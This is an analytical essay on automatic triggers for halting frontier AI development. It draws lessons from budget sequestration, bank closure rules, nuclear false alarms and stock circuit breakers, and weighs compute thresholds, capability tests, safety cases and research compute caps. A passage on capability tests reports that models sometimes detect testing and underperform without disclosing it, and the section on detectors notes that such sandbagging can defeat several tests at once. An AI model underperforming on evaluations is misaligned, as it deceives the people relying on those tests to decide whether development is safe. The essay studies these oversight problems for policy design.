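These rules bind people mainly by changing what happens if nobody agrees. Once the 2013 cuts were in law, anyone who wanted relief had to get a bill through both houses and past the president, so blocking relief was much easier than granting it. The FDIC made a smaller change of this kind in August 2023. If a bank leaves a serious concern uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, an examiner who decides not to escalate it must now justify that decision in writing.

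A delay can protect a rule even when repeal is certain to succeed. Larkmoor could escape its fine by amending its policy, which cost it 22 in all, compared with 30 for halting. Suppose the halt would last six months and cost 5 a month. If an amendment took effect only after two months, Larkmoor would have to halt for those two months first, which would raise the total cost of amending to 32. Halting for the full six months would then be cheaper. With these numbers, any delay of more than about seven weeks would have the same effect.

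The delay on amendments has to be longer than the warning Larkmoor gets before the trigger. If Larkmoor can see the trigger coming three months ahead, it can start to amend then and have the new policy ready in time, just as Congress raised the deficit limits in 1987 shortly before the next cut was due.

Publicity seems less reliable, because it helps to preserve a rule only if voters would be angry to lose it. Automatic cuts hurt many people who would be glad to see the rule go. In December 2002 Congress cancelled four years of possible cuts with wide support in both houses. Supervisors, by contrast, closed banks on schedule even though a bank's status under prompt corrective action is confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight*.

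Who can repeal the rule probably matters more. Congress wrote the budget rules for itself and loosened them when they became painful. Neither a failing bank nor its supervisor could change the 90-day deadline. Congress could have, but few members would have gained much by rescuing one insolvent bank.

### Has an automatic rule done better than discretion?

The bank closures are the best candidate. Banks that failed in the later crisis reported median equity of 1.76 percent of assets shortly before failing, compared with minus 1.03 percent for those that failed from 1980 to 1994. This suggests that supervisors were closing banks earlier, at least judging by the banks' own reported figures. The inspectors general also credit the rule with keeping troubled banks from taking big risks to recover.

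Yet the fund's losses rose from 20.6 percent of failed banks' assets in the earlier period to 25.0 percent in the later one. The FDIC cautioned that the later figure was still an estimate, and the later crisis was much more sudden. Losses might have been higher without the deadline, but comparing two such different crises can't establish this.

The budget rules that replaced Gramm-Rudman-Hollings in 1990 also did fairly well. They capped annual appropriations and required Congress to offset the cost of new benefits and tax cuts. In 1991 a small accidental breach triggered an automatic cut of $13 in every $1 million, which saved $1.4 million. There were no more automatic cuts in the next decade. Keith says that in many years this was because Congress kept its legislation within the rules, although it sometimes had to label spending as an emergency or pass a special law to avoid a cut.

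The 1985 law was meant to force Congress to agree on savings, whereas the 1990 law protected savings that Congress had just agreed on. This may be why the later rules lasted longer, though the strong economy of the late 1990s also made them easier to keep. If the difference in purpose is the reason, an automatic halt would be more useful for holding AI companies to safety standards they have already accepted than for making them agree on standards.

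### From banks to AI companies

An AI company's own policy is much easier to change than any of these laws. Anthropic needed only its board's approval to drop its pause commitment. A law requiring halts would be more like the bank rule, since Larkmoor could not repeal it.

But supervisors closed more than a hundred banks under the 90-day rule in about four years, so closures became routine. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a long halt at one of them would be a national political event, as the budget cuts were. Its investors and customers would ask for an exemption and would be far more likely to get one than the owners of a small bank.

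A bank that has fallen to 2 percent is also already failing, and closing it ends a business that was losing money. An AI trigger, however, fires because a model has become very capable, perhaps when the company is doing better than ever. A closer parallel is a profitable bank taking large risks. Examiners from the 1980s recalled that as long as a bank made money, it was hard to persuade its managers, or even other regulators, that trouble might be ahead.

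GAO designed its first tripwire for banks whose risky practices were still profitable, but that part of its plan never became binding. Most supervisors rarely used even the guidelines that replaced the numerical standards. The official reviews describe no clear case in which an automatic rule stopped a bank from taking risks that were still profitable.

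## Can any trigger be measured well enough to fire by itself?

Bank supervisors agreed on what the closure rule measured. A bank's equity is a line in its accounts, though it often fell to the limit long after examiners had seen trouble coming. AI has no such number, and an automatic halt needs one because a machine or a clerk must be able to read the result without a dispute over what it means.

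Possible triggers lie along a chain of causes. A company spends compute, the compute produces a model with certain abilities, someone misuses those abilities or the model acts dangerously on its own, and people get hurt. Measurement is easy at the start of the chain, since anyone with honest records will count the same number of operations. But the same amount of compute can produce a mediocre model or an excellent one, depending on the data and methods. A serious incident at the end of the chain is easy to recognize, but a trigger based on it fires too late to prevent it. The triggers that are easiest to measure are often the least informative because they are so far from the harm, and someone has to judge every link in between.

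| Trigger | How exactly can people measure it? | How closely does it track danger? | What must someone still judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very exactly, with honest records | Loosely, and less each year | Where to set the limit, and when to lower it |
| Capability test | Roughly | Fairly closely, if the model does its best | Which tasks to use and how hard to push the model |
| Length of task a model can complete | Often only to within a factor of two or more | Well for general ability, poorly for a specific danger | Which tasks count and how long people need for them |
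| Reported incident | Clearly, once someone notices and reports it | Closely, but late | How serious it was |
| Rejected safety case | Only through a reviewer's verdict | Very closely, if the reviewer is right | Almost everything |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Perhaps to within several percent, with strong auditing | Loosely | Which work makes models more capable |
| Fixed waiting period | To the day | Hardly at all | What counts as a new model, and as using it |

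### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Crossing these thresholds brings duties such as assessing risks, reporting serious incidents or publishing a safety framework, but it doesn't halt development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

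*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best options for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Mistakes do fairly little harm when a threshold triggers only scrutiny, because the developer of a harmless model has to complete some paperwork. They would do far more harm if the same threshold triggered a halt. The largest models of 2026 were probably trained with well over 10²⁶ operations, so a halt set at that level would stop all of their developers at once, whatever the models could do.

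A threshold also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that the model behind Larkmoor's 7 percent result took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A legislature responds by halting any future run that passes 10²⁶, a quarter as much, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. But suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After *t* years, an equally capable model needs only

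4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations.

The compute needed to match Larkmoor's model falls to the trigger's limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 15 months. From then on, any developer with up-to-date methods could train an equally capable model without setting off the trigger. After three years, this would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a seventh of the limit. These figures assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. If it fell by half each year, it would reach the limit after two years, and if it fell to a tenth, after about seven months.

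Many separate improvements contribute to this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining alone that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. They can also let a finished model use more computation per answer, which adds nothing to the count of training operations.

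The legislature could lower the limit to keep up, but to know by how much, someone has to find out how capable the newer and smaller models are. So although the operations can be counted exactly, setting the limit depends on capability tests.

### Why ability is getting harder to measure

The companies' biology tests showed that a model can pass the easy tests while its results on the hard ones remain ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to build a more general measure, called the time horizon. Its testers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A legislature might want to halt development when a model reaches a time horizon of, say, 40 hours.

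METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure.

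One difficulty is that models become too capable for the tests to measure precisely. The tasks used for the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say only that its time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Longer tasks help, but someone has to design them and estimate how long people would need to complete them.

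The other difficulty is that a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. METR's update therefore included tasks that call for judgment, as Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are probably better tests of whether AI could take over research, but their results depend on the scorers' opinions.

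Time horizons are much better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for telling whether one model has crossed a threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that METR placed at 40 hours might then belong at 17 or at 92. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size could move the date of a halt by almost five months either way.

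The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A legislator who used past jumps to estimate how much warning a 40-hour trigger would give could easily be wrong.

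Even an accurate time horizon might be a poor guide to work inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that models complete in 80 percent of attempts in real use. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Part of this gap may come from how Naam converts one benchmark into another, but the gap is too large to ignore.

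Evaluators could instead go inside a company and ask how much AI is speeding up its research. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own threshold for a "highly capable" model is also a doubled pace. If the two baselines are comparable, METR's best guess falls almost exactly on the threshold, and its range extends well to either side.

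METR had unusually good access, and more data might not have settled the matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, arguing that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. A trigger based on how much AI was speeding up research might fire under one of these analyses and not the other.

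All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Researchers have found that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and that some have done worse than they could on certain tasks without disclosing it. If Larkmoor's model gave its volunteers slightly worse advice than it could, the result might be 4 percent instead of 7, and training would continue. Nobody knows how common this is in tests for dangerous abilities, and a low score usually means that a model lacks the ability. But testers still have to judge whether they have seen the model's best work. Compute thresholds at least avoid this problem, because doing badly on a test doesn't change the number of operations counted.

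### Incidents and safety cases

Using a reported incident as the trigger avoids most of these problems because nobody has to predict anything. But people can agree on what happened and still disagree about what should follow. OpenAI restarted its largest run less than two months after its security incident of July 2026. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) cites the same incident, along with security failures at Anthropic, as sufficient evidence that development at full speed is unsafe.

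If a law listed the kinds of incident that trigger a halt, the company that monitors its models most closely would report the most incidents and halt most often, while a careless company would carry on. Westover raises a similar objection to blocking models that reviewers judge dangerous. Blocking them would discourage companies from releasing models or running them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests, and the public would know less about what AI can do.

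Requiring a safety case changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under Larkmoor's original rule, training continues unless a test shows danger. If the company instead needs an accepted safety case, it has to stop unless it can show the model is safe. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results might have led to a halt under such a rule. A designer could automate every part of the rule except the reviewer's verdict on the safety case.

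### Limits on risk or limits on research?

In late 2026 this problem divided people who agreed that AI development should slow down. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should develop model capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposes letting the government block any release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. He also proposes the waiting period, which would apply even if no one had found a danger.

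Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using risky models internally than make them move compute away from research. He mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026).

In August, the AI Futures Project, whose members favor limits on research compute, had made a good case for limits tied to risk. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as an example, that regulators could require each company to create less than a 1 percent risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's measured risk. They could also keep improving their models when the safety case was strong,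 which would leave more time to use capable AI for safety research. A cap on research compute doesn't reward any of this, because under a 15 percent cap Larkmoor would get the same 15 percent whether its safeguards were excellent or useless.

The same post calls limits on compute and on the models used for research "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk, and offers an enforced risk threshold as a best guess at the ideal system. But it warns that such a system is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessment is subjective.

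Westover, writing for the same group in November, thinks this problem is decisive for now, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to make judgments without a principled basis, in a confusing debate and under great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, leaving companies to carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Reviewers might also favor one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

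Westover's second argument applies even if the verdicts are perfect. Suppose regulators had a magic box that correctly predicted whether using a given model in a given way would cause direct harm. A company might still develop methods that a hostile state could steal, without ever using a dangerous model itself. And a halt that began only when the box predicted harm might come too late to negotiate with other countries. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than you think.

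As a stopgap, Westover would have the government restrict AI research directly. It could bar companies from using any AI model less than six months old for that research, or limit the compute they use for it, perhaps to 10 percent of what they were using at the end of 2026. These rules don't depend on anyone detecting a danger, because Westover thinks there is already enough evidence to slow down. So the government would make the most contested judgment when it adopts the rule.

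The two sides are closer than this suggests. Lifland thinks the government should have the power Amodei wants to give it, even though contested judgments seem unavoidable, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Westover concedes that, ideally, a competent organization would weigh everything relevant and decide how much AI research should go ahead at each point, but doubts that people could agree on this or write it into law.

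Westover seems right about the near future. Bank supervisors had far better information than AI reviewers do, and they still often delayed when they had discretion. But if a research cap stayed in place for years, it would matter more that the cap is not tied to risk, since it would hold back the safest methods along with the most dangerous.

### What an auditor would have to count

A cap on research compute also requires judgments, though smaller ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 percent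 of its compute to about 19 percent and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers.

Larsen and Dean admit that the line between safety and capability research is hard to define. Suppose Larkmoor trains a system to catch its agents' mistakes, and this also makes the agents better at planning. Larsen and Dean would count this as capability research, because they include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, but some valuable safety work must then compete for the capped 15 percent. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around the classification problem, which was to make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. Companies would then have little to gain by hiding valuable capability research there.

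Companies could also run jobs on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue on the proposal's website that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

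Still, these judgments differ from a verdict on a safety case. An auditor can sample thirty projects, find two in the wrong category and correct the total. No single judgment stops a company's most valuable run, so the company has less reason to pressure the person who makes it.

A calendar can measure the waiting period, but someone must still judge when it applies and what it forbids. In Amodei's version, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may not be used to enhance future frontier models during the wait. If Larkmoor improved its model in twenty small steps, it could argue that no step was significant. An engineer might also use the new model to fix the software that schedules experiments, and someone would have to decide whether this enhances the next model.

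### How much time would each rule buy?

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that the cap would have a much larger effect than the waiting period.

| Rule | Estimated delay | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15 percent of compute for capability research | About a year before the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Starts in January 2027 | Larsen and Dean |
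| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work | Starts in January 2027; covers every small improvement to a model | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60 days | 126 days before superintelligence | Research continues with the best model already in use | Gould and Bostock |

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add less time than that. But all of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and Larsen and Dean call their own figure rough. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the rule would cover every small improvement.

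A simple calculation shows where the effect of a cap comes from. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a company cuts its research compute from 64 percent of the total to 15 percent and its labor stays the same, the speed of its software progress is multiplied by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52. A year's progress would then take nearly two years, which is at least consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate. The slowdown might be larger, because AI systems that do research also need compute and the cap would leave less for them.

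The exponent on compute matters a great deal. If it were 0.2, the same cap would slow progress by only about a quarter. Tadepalli found that extra compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that a cap would work well. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of compute for experiments. This counts against the strongest claims that compute limits research, though Davidson thinks the limit could still appear later. Barnett's study of pretraining innovations is another reason for caution, because it concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow them dramatically.

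A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. If Larkmoor's total compute grew to 4.3 times its original size, 15 percent of the new total would be about as much compute as the 64 percent it used before. Westover's limit avoids this because it is based on spending at the end of 2026.

The effect of the waiting period depends more on how fast AI is improving. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. If that happens, a model from 60 days ago might be noticeably worse at research than the newest one. If progress is slower, the gap would be smaller and the wait would presumably delay research less.

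Elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as deployment lags (which include waiting periods), or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting effects. They think the two are close enough that the politically easier one should probably come first.

### Choosing and changing the number

Measurement cannot determine which threshold a legislature should choose. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that models should be perhaps nine months old before companies use them for AI research. Westover suggests six months, and Amodei two or three. They could agree about every test result and still choose differently, because they disagree about how close the danger is and how much progress is worth giving up to avoid it.

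Someone also has to keep the number up to date. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo recommend giving this job to a capable body that would conduct regular reviews, guided by a statement of purpose in the law. Amodei would similarly let a qualified agency lengthen his waiting period substantially. Little of this exists so far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that policymakers would still have to create much of what a plan proposed by OpenAI depends on, including threshold definitions and institutions to assess models.

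Whoever can update a trigger can also weaken it. A two-year delay before changes take effect, like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested, would make weakening it harder. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold would end up nine times too high after two years.

The legislature could instead write the change into the law, so that the threshold falls by two-thirds each year without a new decision, but it would then be relying on its forecast of efficiency. After two years, the threshold would be about eleven times too high if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, and less than half of what it should be if efficiency had only doubled each year. Somebody would have to test the models to find out how much efficiency had improved.

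## What happens when a trigger fires wrongly or fails to fire?

Larkmoor has so far relied on a single trial, but a real company tests each model for many dangers, and every added test can give a wrong result. Suppose Larkmoor runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that none fires is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so there is about a 33 percent chance of at least one false trigger. If Larkmoor repeats the tests every three months, the chance of at least one false trigger within a year is about 80 percent.

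The company could make every test harder to set off. Cutting each test's false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would lower the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 tests to about 2 percent. But a test that needs stronger evidence before it fires will also miss more real dangers.

### Making detectors vote

Engineers have the same problem in refineries and chemical plants, where a needless shutdown is expensive and a missed leak can kill people. They often install three sensors and set the plant to shut down when any two detect danger. One faulty sensor then can't cause a shutdown by itself or prevent one when the other two detect danger.

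Suppose each of three detectors raises a false alarm 2 percent of the time and misses 10 percent of dangers, and their errors are independent. If two must agree, the chance of a false trigger is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 percent,

and the chance of a missed danger is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

Voting therefore produces fewer misses and fewer false triggers than a single detector. If instead any one detector can stop the plant, misses almost disappear but false triggers become much more common.

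| Rule | False triggers, independent errors | Missed dangers, independent errors | False triggers, half of errors shared | Missed dangers, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The last two columns assume that half of each detector's errors have a cause common to all three. As a result, all three raise a false alarm at once 1 percent of the time, and all three miss 5 percent of dangers. Voting can't correct these errors because every detector makes them. Requiring two detectors to agree now produces almost nine times as many false triggers as it would if the errors were independent, and letting any one detector trigger a halt misses 50 times as many dangers.

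Different tests of an AI model probably share many errors. If Larkmoor's testers don't know how to get a model's best performance, they will underestimate its abilities on all three tests, and a model that deliberately underperforms on one test may do so on the others. A fourth test of the same kind would add little. Larkmoor would do better with detectors that fail for different reasons, such as a laboratory trial, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and a log of what its agents do on the network.

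### Missiles that did not exist

The designers of America's missile warning system wanted this kind of independence. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and minutes later radars tracked the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) calls this cross-check a critical feature of the system. It also reports that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences about doubtful detections that might have been threats to North America. An automatic response triggered at that level would have fired about twice a week. The officers escalated four alarms to more senior people, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

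One of the four came on November 9, 1979. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test on the computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, and somehow its output reached the live warning display. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the matching screens made a local glitch seem unlikely. They matched because they were all showing the same false data. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

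Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. The aide said the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls in the 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

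On June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. The display then cleared, but soon showed land-based missiles. The alarms were false. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly putting the digit 2 into messages that normally contained only zeros.

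Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was still running. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

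The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983, at a much more dangerous time. A secret American review later concluded the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors the alarm was a malfunction. He thought five missiles were too few for a first strike, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

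### Good judgment or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater credit people with preventing any irrevocable reaction in June 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control. The officers seem to have used their judgment well. A programmer might not have thought to write a rule about implausible patterns of digits, or about how many missiles a sensible enemy would fire.

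But the alarms make a stronger case for requiring independent evidence than for relying on discretion. A machine that launched only when satellites and radars both reported an attack would not have launched in 1979, 1980 or 1983. Brzezinski, by contrast, was ready to recommend retaliation until he heard that the other warning systems showed nothing. Petrov later admitted that he had never been certain the alarm was false. He thought a colleague in his place might well have passed it on, though his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

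Three good outcomes are also very little evidence. People with only an even chance of handling each alarm correctly would still get all three right one time in eight. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that a false alert could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought American plans to launch while under attack had weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

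The two senators also worried that controllers might dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. They asked whether the controllers, who were good at recognizing bad data, could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of it. Repeated false alarms give people good reason to doubt the next alarm.

Such doubt is less useful when the response is easy to undo. In June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack, which came close to automatic enforcement. The false alarms wasted some fuel and sleep. An AI halt is far more disruptive, but in how easily it can be undone, it is closer to those alerts than to a launch.

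### Stopping the stock market

Stock exchanges have much more experience with reversible automatic halts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) presents trading halts as a model for AI because exchanges set the trigger level in advance, when everyone is calm.

In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and trading firms, describes how these numbers came about.

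The exchanges adopted their first triggers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day. The triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. The exchanges later raised them to 350 and 550 points, but the market rose so much that by October 1997 a 350-point fall was only 4.5 percent. Both triggers fired on October 27, and the second closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, found little sign of trouble that would have justified a halt.

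In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and raised the lowest trigger to 10 percent. On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes. The fall was too small to halt trading, and a slightly larger one would not have halted it either, because the rule did not allow a halt for a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the trigger to 7 percent.

The exchanges corrected one false trigger and then one missed trigger, and neither did lasting damage. AI developers might be able to learn from false triggers in the same way, but a missed trigger could lead to far more harm before they learned from it.

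The present rule fired four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic, each time after the index had fallen 7 percent. On March 16, the index fell that far one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on schedule each time, but the Chicago exchange that trades stock index futures still halted trading manually, after hearing the news on a conference call. Traders there exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the minute or so this took.

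The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence was that prices became steadier after trading resumed. But nobody knows what would have happened on those days without the halts, and the group's members run or trade on the exchanges whose rule they were judging. Hui Chen, an economist at MIT, asked whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock", according to MIT Sloan. If share prices were falling because companies were worth less, the halts only delayed an adjustment that had to happen.

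### Rushing to sell before the halt

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Both triggers fired on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on January 7, when the market was open for a total of less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

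One possible reason is the magnet effect, in which a trigger helps cause the event it is supposed to detect. Suppose the market has fallen 6 percent and trading will halt at 7 percent. An investor who might need to sell today can't count on being able to do so in an hour, so she sells now. Others do the same, and their sales push the market down to 7 percent when it might otherwise have recovered.

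*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a model of investors who know that a halt may come. As the market approaches the trigger, trading and volatility rise sharply, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines limits on how far individual shares can rise in a day. By one measure, the pull toward those limits was six times as strong when the whole market came within 3 percentage points of a halt, but the evidence came from only a small group of stocks.

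The American record in 2020 gives the idea less support. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back just before the March halts. The MWCB Working Group notes that the index fell no further than 6.07 percent on March 11. After each of the four halts, the index fell below the 7 percent level again or continued down, but it never reached a 13 percent decline.

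That evidence is weaker than the group suggests. By the group's count, the index fell 6 percent on only five days between the introduction of a related rule on individual stocks and the end of the study, and on four of those days the loss reached 7 percent. A magnet effect would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary panic.

The Chinese and American results may both be right. The 7 percent trigger halts American trading for 15 minutes, but in China it closed the market for the rest of the day. China's two triggers were also only two percentage points apart, so when the market reopened after the first halt, it was already close to the second. American regulators suspected a similar problem in 1997. The working group draws no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, the only American one that now closes the market for the day, because it has never fired.

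### A rush before an AI threshold

If the magnet effect grows with the length of the halt, it could be strong in AI, where a halt might last for months. Suppose Larkmoor's volunteers succeed 4 percent of the time in March, and the company expects the June trial to exceed the limit of 5 percent. It could rent extra chips and train as fast as possible until then. It could also release its current model early, or use it heavily to generate training data for the next one. The faster training might then push the success rate past 5 percent in May, a month before the trial.

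Competitors would have even more reason to hurry if the halt applied to all of them. The halt would preserve whatever lead each company had on the day training stopped, so each would want its best model finished by then. The rule would still stop training eventually, but the dangerous capability could arrive sooner and with less testing than without the rule.

Companies might instead hold back, as the WFE found traders did. Larkmoor could stay below 5 percent by training more slowly, which would be a good result, or by working on abilities that the trial does not measure, which would not. Nobody knows which response is more likely.

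Making the trigger harder to anticipate or less abrupt may partly solve the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a halt tied to the market's volatility creates a weaker magnet effect than one tied to its price. Regulators could similarly test Larkmoor on dates it does not know in advance. They could also cut its training compute by a quarter for each percentage point above 2 percent, so crossing any one line would matter less.

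### Agents that found a message board

Nuclear and stock market alarms usually track a number chosen in advance. OpenAI's 2026 security incident was harder to recognize because nobody had expected what the agents did.

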